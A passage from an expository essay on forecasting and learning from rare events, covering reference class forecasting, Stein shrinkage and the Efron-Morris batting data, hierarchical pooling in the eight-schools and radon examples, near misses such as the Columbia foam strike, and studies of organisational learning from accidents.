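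*Reference class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a group of past cases, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new case within it. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed it for large construction projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Actual costs were 28% higher than estimated on average, 45% higher for rail and 20% higher for roads.

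In 2004, guidance for the British government used such records to recommend how much planners should add to a cost estimate. For rail projects, it recommended adding 40% if planners accepted a 50% chance of an overrun, and 57% if they wanted to reduce that chance to 20%. For roads, the figures were 15% and 32%. Trams run on rails but often share streets with cars. The guidance counted them as rail, so a tram line estimated at £100 million would need a budget of £157 million to reduce the chance of an overrun to 20%. If trams had counted as roads, the budget would have been £132 million.

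The overruns are strong evidence that planners' estimates were too low on average. They do not show how well the additions work once planners expect them, because a planner who wants approval could lower the original estimate to offset the addition.

There is also some evidence from business. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investments and found that forming a group of comparable deals worked better than relying on a few familiar ones. The average of a few cases is noisy, and the cases that come to mind are often unusual successes or failures. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011), in *Before You Make That Big Decision*, likewise warn executives that a team recommending a deal may have relied on a faulty comparison with an earlier case.

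But people can choose the comparison group that gives the answer they want. *The Outside View's Domain*, an online forum post, makes fun of this with an imaginary dialogue in which Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. When the other speaker objects that the two cases are different, Plato replies that research favours the outside view over looking at differences.

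Choosing a convenient group can distort a forecast a lot, even if every group is relevant. Suppose an owner looks up five groups of ten sales each, all with a true completion rate of 50%, and quotes the one with the best record. On average, the owner will quote 68%, and a buyer who quotes the worst of the five will quote 32%.

Choosing the group before looking up its results prevents this distortion. Forecasters can also report the rates for several plausible groups, so that readers can see how much the choice matters. It probably doesn't matter much if the rates range from 45% to 55%, but if they range from 15% to 90%, as for Big Brown, the forecaster needs a reason to prefer one group.

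### Eighteen batters and the cars of Chicago

People can use a group of cases in part, by *partial pooling*, instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. A mathematical result shows that this is often better even when the group seems irrelevant.

In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein studied how to estimate several averages at once when each estimate has a bell-shaped error of the same known size. The obvious method is to estimate each average from its own data. Stein proved that if there are at least three averages, a method that moves every estimate part of the way towards a common point has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) explains that this point can be any fixed value. If the point is the average of the estimates themselves, there must be at least four averages to estimate.

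Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on baseball players. They took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and predicted the share of successful attempts, or hits, over the rest of it. The formula is

estimate = *M* + (1 − (*N* − 3)σ²/*S*) × (own average − *M*)

where *N* is the number of players, *M* is the average of their averages, σ² is the variance that luck gives each player's average, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the players' averages and *M*.

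The formula compares how much the players' results differ with how much they would differ through luck alone. For these players, *M* was 26.5% and luck gave each average a variance of 0.0043. The sum *S* was 0.082, so (*N* − 3)σ²/*S* is 15 × 0.0043 ÷ 0.082, or about 0.79, and each player's own record got a weight of only 0.21. This is a credibility weight estimated from the data, so nobody has to guess how much the players differ. If their averages had been further apart, *S* would have been larger and their own records would have counted for more.

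Roberto Clemente had the best early record, with 18 hits in 45 attempts, or 40%. The formula lowers this to 29.4%. Over all 18 players, the formula's typical error was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for the players' own early averages. Efron and Morris measured the errors on a slightly different scale and found that the formula reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.5. The formula's prediction was closer than the early average for 15 of the 18 players.

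Most of this gain came from using the group average. Predicting 26.5% for everyone would have given a typical error of 3.7 points. With 45 attempts, σ/√*n* is 6.6 points, so by the pooling test the group average is the better guide for any player whose true rate is within 6.6 points of it. Judging by the rest of the season, that was every player except Clemente.

Baseball players have a lot in common, so it may not seem surprising that they help to predict each other. But Stein's proof does not require the averages to be related. Efron and Morris made this point by adding the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the batters, an example that Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss in detail. Suppose that in a sample of 45 cars, 18 are foreign and 27 are domestic. We can treat the cars as a nineteenth batter and count either the foreign ones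 or the domestic ones as hits:

| Group | Estimate for Clemente | Estimate for the cars | Typical error for the 18 batters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batters only | 29% | none | 3.5 points |
| Batters and share of foreign cars (40%) | 31% | 31% foreign | 3.6 points |
| Batters and share of domestic cars (60%) | 36% | 48% domestic | 4.6 points |

The predictions for the batters were still more accurate than their early averages, which missed by 6.5 points. However, adding the domestic cars removed about a third of the reduction in squared error. The 60% estimate was so far from the others that it made *S* much larger, so the formula gave every player's own record more weight. This helped Clemente, who finished the season at 34.6%, but it made most of the other predictions worse.

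The estimates for the cars also contradict each other, because 31% foreign and 48% domestic add up to only 79%. Vassend and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with the players, since we could record some players' failures instead of their hits. Stein's guarantee holds for any of these choices, but the individual estimates depend on which one we make.

The guarantee covers only the expected total error, so any single estimate can get worse. If you care only about Chicago's cars, a lower total error across 18 baseball players doesn't help you. The improvement is large when the averages are similar, because *S* is then small. Unrelated averages usually produce a large *S* and almost no improvement.

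### The exceptional case

Clemente's later average of 34.6% was much better than the predicted 29.4%. Fans would have expected this, because he had been an outstanding hitter for years. A method that reduces total error can do badly on the few cases that really are exceptional, which Efron calls the "Clemente problem".

Efron and Morris had anticipated the difficulty, and included Clemente in the data partly to test the method on an extreme player. They limited how far the formula could move any estimate. A limit of 0.68 standard errors gave Clemente 35%, almost exactly right. But it also lowered the prediction for Thurman Munson, who had started with 18%, from 24% to 22%, and he hit 31.6% for the rest of the season. With this limit, the formula reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.0 instead of 3.5. A looser limit gave a factor of 3.9, but with 18 players the difference could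 easily be luck.

Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the assumption that true abilities follow a bell curve, which makes exceptional players very improbable. They tried priors with *heavier tails*, which make extreme abilities less improbable. One, based on the Cauchy distribution, moves estimates for ordinary players towards the average, but this effect fades away the farther a player is from the average. Their best versions reduced the prediction error by up to 7%.

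Forty-five attempts are too few to show that Clemente's extreme start reflected ability and Munson's did not. Clemente's earlier seasons are a better group for him than the other 17 players because they could show whether his start reflected ability. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2010) to comments on the article treats the batting averages as cure rates for 18 drugs, where lowering the best drug's estimate from 40% to 29% might be a serious mistake. Efron wrote that evidence from a group can be "a dangerous sword to wield", and hoped for a theory of how relevant a group is to one of its members.

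### Eight schools

Stein's formula requires every average to have an error of the same size, which is rare in practice. Rubin (1981), in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, combined evidence from eight schools, each of which had run an experiment on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The physicist Phil Price (2014) lists the results in a blog post. In the table, each school's effect is its estimated gain in SAT points:

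| School | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 28 | 8 | −3 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Standard error | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 18 |

Neither School A's own result of 28 points nor the average of about 8 seems like the right estimate of how much coaching helped there. The other schools' results make 28 look too high. The average, which gives more weight to the more precise results, assumes that coaching works equally well everywhere, but the other schools had different teachers and students.

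Rubin's compromise was to assume that the true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ. If τ is known, School A's own result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + 15²), and the average gets the rest. School E has a smaller standard error, so it keeps more of its own result:

| True effects differ by (τ) | Weight on A's own result | Estimate for A | Estimate for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 8 | 8 |
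| 5 points | 0.10 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 points | 0.31 | 14 | 3 |
| 20 points | 0.64 | 21 | 1 |
| No pooling | 1 | 28 | −1 |

If the true effects were all the same, the squared distances of the eight results from their average, each divided by that result's squared standard error, would add up to about 7. They add up to 4.7, so the schools differ less than luck alone would usually produce. This favours small values of τ, but eight schools are too few to rule out moderate ones.

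Rubin's method averages over all the plausible values of τ, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Price reports an estimate of about 10 points for School A, with a 50% chance that the true effect is between 7 and 16. Price adds that the answer hardly depends on the prior for τ, as long as the prior does not force τ to be very small or very large.

The calculation relies on a judgement about how similar the cases are. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, a tutorial, quotes the textbook explanation that there was no prior reason to think any programme was more effective than another, or that some were more alike than others. If four of the schools had shared a teacher, it would make sense to pool those four more closely with each other than with the rest.

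Price used the same method to estimate indoor levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in the counties of Minnesota. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, at 500 becquerels per cubic metre, but that average came from only two homes. Counties with more than 100 measurements averaged between 83 and 136. Partial pooling, with some information about the counties, gave an estimate of 192 for Lac Qui Parle, give or take 29. This is still high because the two homes provided some evidence that the county's radon levels were high.

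### Weighting cases by similarity

Partial pooling usually treats every member of a group as equally relevant. Someone with a varied list of past cases may prefer to weight each one separately. In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (2005), the economists Antoine Billot, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed that one simple condition leads to this approach. The condition is that if one set of cases would lead you to give an event a 40% chance and another set would lead you to 60%, the combined set should lead you to a figure between the two.

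If beliefs always combine like this, they proved that, apart from some special cases, the probability must be

probability = sum of (similarity × result) / sum of similarities

where a result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Each past case gets one number for its similarity to the new one. If all the numbers are equal, the formula gives the ordinary base rate. If some cases get 1 and others 0, it gives the rate in a reference class, so choosing a class is an extreme form of weighting.

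For example, suppose a founder finds 125 past sales and assigns these weights:

| Past sales | Number | Completed | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies of the same size | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 |
| Other software companies | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.5 |
| Other companies | 100 | 70 (70%) | 0.1 |

The weights add up to 5 + 10 + 10 = 25, and completed sales account for 2 + 6 + 7 = 15 of that, so the estimate is 60%. The five closest sales alone would give 40%, with a standard error of about 22 points. All 125 sales counted equally would give 67%. The weighted cases have an effective sample size of about 57, which makes the standard error about 6.5 points. That standard error accounts only for chance, and the estimate could also be off because the weights are wrong.

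The theorem does not determine the weights, which can come from knowledge of how an outcome arises. For example, a founder who thinks sales collapse mainly because buyers cannot raise the money should give more weight to sales with similarly financed buyers than to sales in the same industry. The weights can also come from past results. Acquirers did better when a target resembled their earlier ones, which suggests that the researchers measured a relevant kind of similarity.

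Another approach is to adjust each case for how it differs. Efron gives the example of a 55-year-old who wants to donate a kidney. Researchers had measured kidney function in 157 healthy volunteers, but only one was 55, with a score of −0.01. Scores fell steadily with age, and a straight line fitted to all 157 gave −1.46 for a 55-year-old. Most statisticians would trust the line's estimate. The other 156 volunteers become useful once we know how age affects the score, but the estimate depends on the assumption that a straight line fits.

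People can test a judgement of similarity by hiding the result of a past case, predicting it from the others, and repeating this for every case. The similarity weights that give the smallest prediction error are the best supported. Lovallo and colleagues took this approach with film revenues. They compared existing forecasting methods with a model that weights past films by similarity, and report good results for the model.

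A rule might predict well for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. Price had grouped Minnesota's counties by the type of rock beneath them, and tested the grouping against random groups of neighbouring counties of about the same size. The rock types predicted radon only slightly better than the random groups, so most of the improvement came from pooling neighbouring counties.

These tests need many cases. Suppose one set of weights gives a 60% chance for a certain kind of sale, another gives 50%, and the true chance is 60%. Detecting the difference in squared prediction error with the usual power takes about 750 sales. A founder with one company cannot run such a test, but a data firm or an association of brokers could, and every founder could then use the result.

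One reader of Price's post objected that the published test of the radon method used only counties with at least 50 measurements, although the method matters most for counties with very few. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using only two measurements from a large county to predict the rest, but they must still judge that large counties are similar enough to small ones.

### When treating everything alike works best

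Sometimes the differences between cases are so hard to measure that ignoring them works better than estimating them. An investor who divides money among several assets, such as shares in different industries, could use past returns to estimate which mixture best balances return and risk, or could put an equal amount into each without using any data.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared these approaches in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They tested 14 methods of calculating a mixture on seven sets of real returns, judging each by how it did in later months. None was consistently better than an equal split. Using figures typical of American shares, they calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat an equal split of 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50. Investors who use these methods often have five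 or ten years of data.

The pooling test roughly explains why the waits are so long. Suppose the true average returns of different assets typically differ from the group average by 2 percentage points. An asset's own record becomes a better guide than the group average only once its standard error falls below 2 points. As with the share index, that takes 100 years if yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%. A method that calculates the best mixture of assets also tends to put the most money into those whose returns it has overestimated, which makes the errors more expensive.

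Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the problem was the short records, not the calculation. Estimates of average returns from a few recent years are often implausible. When they used longer records, or simple but plausible assumptions, the calculated mixtures usually did better than equal splits. This fits the pooling test, since a plausible assumption about returns is a form of outside evidence. It also means that the equal split beat only methods that relied heavily on short records.

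In *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011), Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou combined the equal split with calculated mixtures, choosing the weights to reduce the expected loss from estimation errors. The combinations did better than the calculated mixtures alone, and better than the equal split in most tests. Partial pooling thus helped here too, although the equal split is much simpler and was hard to beat by a wide margin.

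An equal split still depends on the choice of group. An investor who splits money equally among four share funds and one bond fund puts 80% into shares. With one share fund and four bond funds, 20% goes into shares. The investor doesn't have to estimate how the funds differ, but someone has to decide which funds are on the list.

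## How can more be learned from each case?

A founder who has run out of comparable sales can try to learn more from the one they have. A sale lasts for months and leaves behind hundreds of emails, several drafts of a contract and a dozen people with opinions about what happened. Counting wins or prices uses very little of this information. In aviation, accidents are now so rare that organisations that learn only from them have few chances to learn. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends treating unique events as "detailed stories rather than single data points".

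### More aspects, more interpretations, more histories

March, Sproull and Tamuz proposed experiencing actual events more richly and simulating events that did not happen. Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, divide the richer experience into three parts.

People can learn more from an event by paying attention to more aspects of it while it is still going on. If one of three bidders drops out, the founder can ask at once what that means for the price and how the other two will interpret it. Someone who waits for the final price learns only whether the decisions worked as a whole, and may have forgotten most of them by then.

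People can also collect more interpretations of the same event. If a bidder withdraws, the founder may blame the price, the lawyer may blame a lawsuit in the files, and the finance director may think the bidder ran out of money. March and colleagues expected this to produce a "mosaic of conflicting lessons", which they considered useful.

Finally, people can judge the outcome by more than one standard. An investor may call a quick sale at a low price a success, while the staff who lost their jobs call it a failure. By hearing both views, the founder learns something about what the company values that the price alone doesn't show.

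Beck and Plowman argue that middle managers are well placed to gather interpretations because they deal with both the executives and the people doing the technical work. Their example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, where they think middle managers had too little say, but a single disaster cannot test the argument.

Organisations simulate experience by studying near misses and imagining how events might have gone differently. A team that won a final on penalties can consider that, if one kick had hit the post, it would probably be questioning the tactics it now praises.

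### Agreement is not accuracy

March and colleagues judged these methods by two standards, reliability and validity. Learning is reliable if people come to share a stable interpretation, and valid if the interpretation helps them understand and predict what happens. An organisation needs some agreement to act, but a group can agree on a false story. The researchers did not think their methods guaranteed either reliability or validity.

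Agreement may prove little when people's errors are correlated. Suppose ten managers all say that a sale failed because of the price. If they discussed it over lunch and read the same report, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for effective sample size, their ten opinions would then count as only 1.2 independent ones. If they had seen different parts of the sale and written down their views separately, the correlation might be 0.2, and their opinions would count as 3.6. Collecting people's interpretations before they confer therefore makes any agreement better evidence.

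These discussions can be harder when people disagree about what to learn from a rare event. *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) describes two views. In the first, a rare event is one with a low probability, which people usually estimate from how often it has happened. Someone with this view adds a collapsed sale to the list of past sales and revises the failure rate slightly. In the second, a rare event is an occasion for making sense of something, and its importance comes from the particular features that people notice and act on. Someone with this view wants to know what the collapse revealed about the company, such as that nobody had checked whether it owned its own software.

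Each view suits a different decision. An insurer that covers failed sales needs to know how often sales fail, while the founder who wants to try again next year needs to fix the software rights. The views conflict only when people use a vivid story as evidence of how often something happens, or dismiss a real defect because it has caused trouble only once.

In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, Starbuck (2009) concluded that people seldom learn effectively from such events. They focus so much on a case's peculiarities and outside causes that they see no general lesson in it. Uncertainty also leads them to wishful thinking, caution and playing to an audience. Starbuck thought the strength of people's earlier beliefs mattered most, since people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn.

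Strong beliefs should change slowly, though. If an engineer is 99% sure that a procedure is sound, and an incident is three times as likely when it is unsound, the engineer should still be 97% sure after an incident. It is a mistake, however, to start at 99% without good reason. People can also go wrong by dismissing too much as irrelevant, as the title of Maslach, Branzei and colleagues' *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events* (2018) suggests.

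### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that almost had the rare outcome, such as two aircraft passing within a few metres of each other. Near misses are much more common than accidents and do far less harm. US pilots reported 758 near collisions in the air in 1985 and 102 in 2011, according to the government table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*. With 758 events, chance alone would change the count by only about 4%, so a real change in the rate would soon show.

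However, much of the change might be in the reporting. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, warns that the number of voluntary reports does not reliably indicate how safe flying is. Tamuz describes the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for. Pilots who report an incident get limited protection from punishment, which encourages reports but also leads some pilots to file a few bare facts only to protect themselves.

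The system pools reports from the whole country, so its analysts can see patterns that a single airline would take for isolated events. Pooling requires leaving out the airlines' names, because pilots of competing companies would be reluctant to reveal them. Analysts therefore cannot use the system to detect a problem specific to one airline.

Even a correct warning may not prevent an accident. The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed following distance. The information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

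March and colleagues noted that a near collision is evidence of danger, because the aircraft came close, and of safety, because the pilots avoided a crash. People seem to prefer the reassuring interpretation. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project about as favourably when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and less favourably when the mission had failed. Participants who knew about earlier near misses were also more willing to take a risk.

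The same thing may have happened at NASA. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and there was little follow-up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A few months later foam also broke off *Columbia*, and the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

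A calculation with made-up numbers shows what engineers should have learned from one harmless foam strike. Suppose they think that foam comes off and hits the shuttle on either 1% or 10% of launches, and that a strike destroys the shuttle either 2% or 20% of the time. If they consider all four combinations equally likely, the average chance of a strike is 5.5%, the average chance that it is fatal is 11%, and the risk of losing the shuttle on each launch is 0.055 × 0.11, or 0.6%. Then foam hits the shuttle on one launch and the shuttle survives. The estimated chance of a strike rises to 9.2%, because a strike is ten times as likely at a 10% rate as at a 1% rate. The estimated chance that a strike is fatal falls only from 11% to 10.1%. The estimated risk per launch therefore rises by half, to 0.9%.

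If there are then 20 strikes in total over 200 launches, all harmless, the estimated risk falls to 0.23%. The engineers can now practically rule out that one strike in five is fatal, so some reassurance is justified. But they still cannot rule out that one in 50 is fatal, which would mean losing a shuttle every 500 launches if one launch in ten has a strike.

### Do organisations learn from accidents?

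In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), the management scholar Peter Madsen studied fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to BYU, where Madsen worked, the data covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years, then returned to normal by about the fifth year. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by 7% for a year. Fatal accidents also lowered the risk at other mines, but only by 2.5 to 3%.

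The 85% reduction is based on few events, although the dataset is large. Madsen estimated that a typical mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines would have about 7.5 further fatal accidents in the following two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. One accident is compatible with a true reduction from about a quarter to nearly 100%. Larger and more dangerous mines have more accidents, so the real counts are probably higher, but repeat accidents within two years must still be rare.

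Madsen thought that a death mostly serves as a reminder to follow the mine's existing procedures. Turnover is also high, at 37% a year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only 40% of the people who worked there at the time of an accident would remain after two years and 10% after five, which roughly matches how the effect faded.

Mines may also become safer without learning anything. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) treats a disaster near a mine as making future accidents more expensive for that mine. Managers who expect stricter inspections or heavier penalties have a reason to slow down and take more care, even if they already knew how to prevent accidents.

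In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai compared learning from failure with learning from success. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that they examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they had kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates continued, knowledge from a failure would take almost six years to fall by half, and knowledge from a success about eight months.

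This result may come from the method. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list the launch study among several that relate the chance of failure to both the number of past successes and the number of past failures. They simulated 1,000 attempts that each had a 1% chance of failing, with no learning. This method still found that past failures reduced the risk. When they repeated the simulation many times, it found statistically significant effects about half the time, when it should have done so only 5% of the time.

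One cause appears if we divide a history into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same and every attempt succeeds except the last, so the failure always comes when the organisation has the most past successes. A calculation that holds past failures constant will therefore make successes appear to increase the chance of failure. But the failure rate is not rising over the whole history, so past failures must appear to reduce that chance to offset the effect attributed to successes.

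Bennett and Snyder then tried the usual method on real data from 111,719 American liver transplants, in which about 1.1% of patients died within a day. The results suggested that hospitals learned from these deaths, but the effect was only half as large as in simulated data where patients died at random. In the first transplant after a death, the patient was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day. Consecutive patients may share the same tired team or equipment, so this does not show that deaths make surgeons worse. The test also covered only the next ten transplants, so it would miss slow improvement.

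They do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, whose other adjustments might reduce the problem. Their paper won the best-paper award from the journal Strategy Science (2026), and the award committee thought the flaw might also affect research on companies' experience with acquisitions. If it does, some of the studies that found experienced buyers did slightly better or slightly worse need checking.

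*Learning From Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) offers some evidence that the kind of accident matters. In its data on accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997, airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that a mixture of causes makes people search more deeply, when they might otherwise just blame the pilot. Bennett and Snyder list this study too, because it includes both prior accidents and the airline's age. An airline with only one accident cannot have a variety of causes, so a measure of variety partly reflects the number of accidents.

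Organisations may also forget lessons they have learned. After a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, the launch industry inspected its other rockets, tested how insulation wears and developed tools to protect the wires. Twelve years later the same simple kind of fault destroyed another rocket, according to an article in The Space Review. In *Operationalizing Learning from Rare Events*, Labib, Hadleigh-Dunn and colleagues (2019) compare two disasters that happened twenty years apart and had many of the same causes. They chose the pair for its similarities, so it cannot show how often organisations forget lessons.

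### Breaking a rare event into frequent parts

People can learn about a rare event by studying the parts of it that happen often. A team may go decades without a shoot-out in a final, but its players can take penalties every day.

Suppose a team that scores 75% of its penalties wants to know whether a new technique raises this to 80%. If its opponents still score 75%, that improvement would raise its chance of winning a shoot-out from 50% to about 59%. Detecting the improvement from shoot-out results, with the usual statistical power, would take about 225 shoot-outs. Detecting it from individual kicks would take about 560 kicks, which eleven players could complete in eleven days by taking five each a day. Using kicks instead of shoot-out results is similar to using vote margins instead of election winners, since both record how an outcome came about.

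But a part may behave differently outside the real event. Players score less often in shoot-outs than during matches, and training kicks involve less pressure than either. A technique that helps in training might fail when a title depends on it. The comparison between techniques is still more reliable than either scoring rate alone, because pressure may lower both rates by a similar amount.

Splitting a rare event into parts does not make the estimate of its rate more precise if all the evidence comes from the same few cases. Suppose a brokers' association has records of 1,000 sales. In 100 of them the buyer threatened to withdraw in the last week, and four of those buyers did withdraw. A direct count gives a withdrawal rate of 0.4%, with a typical error of about half that. The association could instead multiply the rate of threats, 10%, by the share of threats that end in withdrawal, 4%.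 This also gives 0.4%, and the estimate is no more precise because the 4% depends on the same four withdrawals.

The split is more useful for detecting change. If a new contract reduces threats from 100 to 60 per 1,000 sales, the difference is more than three standard errors. The corresponding fall in withdrawals, from four to two or three, would look like luck. But the association must assume that the same share of threats still ends in withdrawal. A contract that only discouraged bluffing would reduce threats but not withdrawals.

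Multiplying failure rates can also give a badly wrong answer if the failures are related. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in 100, and engineers have tested each one thousands of times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a power cut disables all three one time in 10,000, the true rate is about 100 times higher. No amount of testing the safeguards separately would reveal this.

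### Rare but predictable

Some rare events can be predicted without a record of past cases because people understand what causes them. *WARNING* (Lo and Mueller, 2010), a paper on why financial models fail, uses eclipses as an example. A given town sees a total solar eclipse about once every 375 years on average. A thousand years of local records would probably contain two or three, and a rate estimated from them would typically be wrong by about 60%. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse centuries ahead because they know how the Earth and Moon move.

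Those astronomers still needed data. They learned the laws of motion from many thousands of observations of planets, falling objects and the Moon on ordinary nights. A theory lets people learn about eclipses from events that look nothing like them but follow the same laws.

Lo and Mueller classify uncertainty by whether more data and computing power could reduce it to known odds fully, partly or not at all. They put economics in the middle, because people's behaviour is less stable than that of physical systems. A founder's sale involves each kind of uncertainty. If the contract lets the buyer withdraw when a bank refuses a loan, a lawyer can find that risk by reading the contract, without any past cases. Estimating how often banks refuse requires past cases, and last year's rate may not hold next year.

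In medicine, *Why statistical inference from clinical trials is likely to generate false and irreproducible results* makes a similar case for studying one patient thoroughly, arguing that researchers can then follow causes and effects without confusion from differences between patients. It concedes that such studies have "uncertain inferential value". Finding a mechanism in one patient shows that it can occur, but researchers need to study other patients to learn how common it is.

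### More details also mean more explanations

The main objection to all these methods is that a richer account of a case supplies more possible explanations, without supplying another independent outcome. Suppose a founder compares sales that succeeded with sales that failed and records a list of yes-or-no details about each, such as whether the buyer was foreign. Assume that none of the details matters and that each is equally likely to be present or absent. Some will still match the results perfectly by chance:

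| Sales compared | Perfect matches among 20 details | Perfect matches among 100 details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

With a single sale, every detail matches the outcome perfectly, which is why people can always explain one case. Each extra sale halves the number of false explanations, so it offsets a doubling of the details considered. Real outcomes also depend on luck, so even a true cause will not match perfectly, and the founder needs more sales than the table suggests.

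The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a partial answer in *"Degrees of Freedom" and the Case Study* (1975). A theory about one case usually makes many predictions that an investigator can check. For example, if a buyer withdrew because its bank refused a loan, there should be a letter from the bank, and the buyer should have started asking about payment dates in the final weeks.

Suppose the founder considers ten explanations equally likely, then finds a message that is eight times as probable if the bank's refusal was the cause as under any other explanation. The chance that the refusal was the cause rises from 10% to 47%. With two explanations it would have risen from 50% to 89%, and with 100 it would have risen from 1% to 7%. Additional explanations do weaken the evidence, as the objection holds. But two more equally strong messages would raise the 47% to 98%, if all three are independent.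 Details can therefore settle what happened in one case if they fit one explanation much better than the others and the founder did not invent that explanation to fit them.

Even then, the founder knows why one sale failed. That is still only one case for estimating how often banks refuse loans to buyers, and the founder found it by looking at a sale that had already failed.
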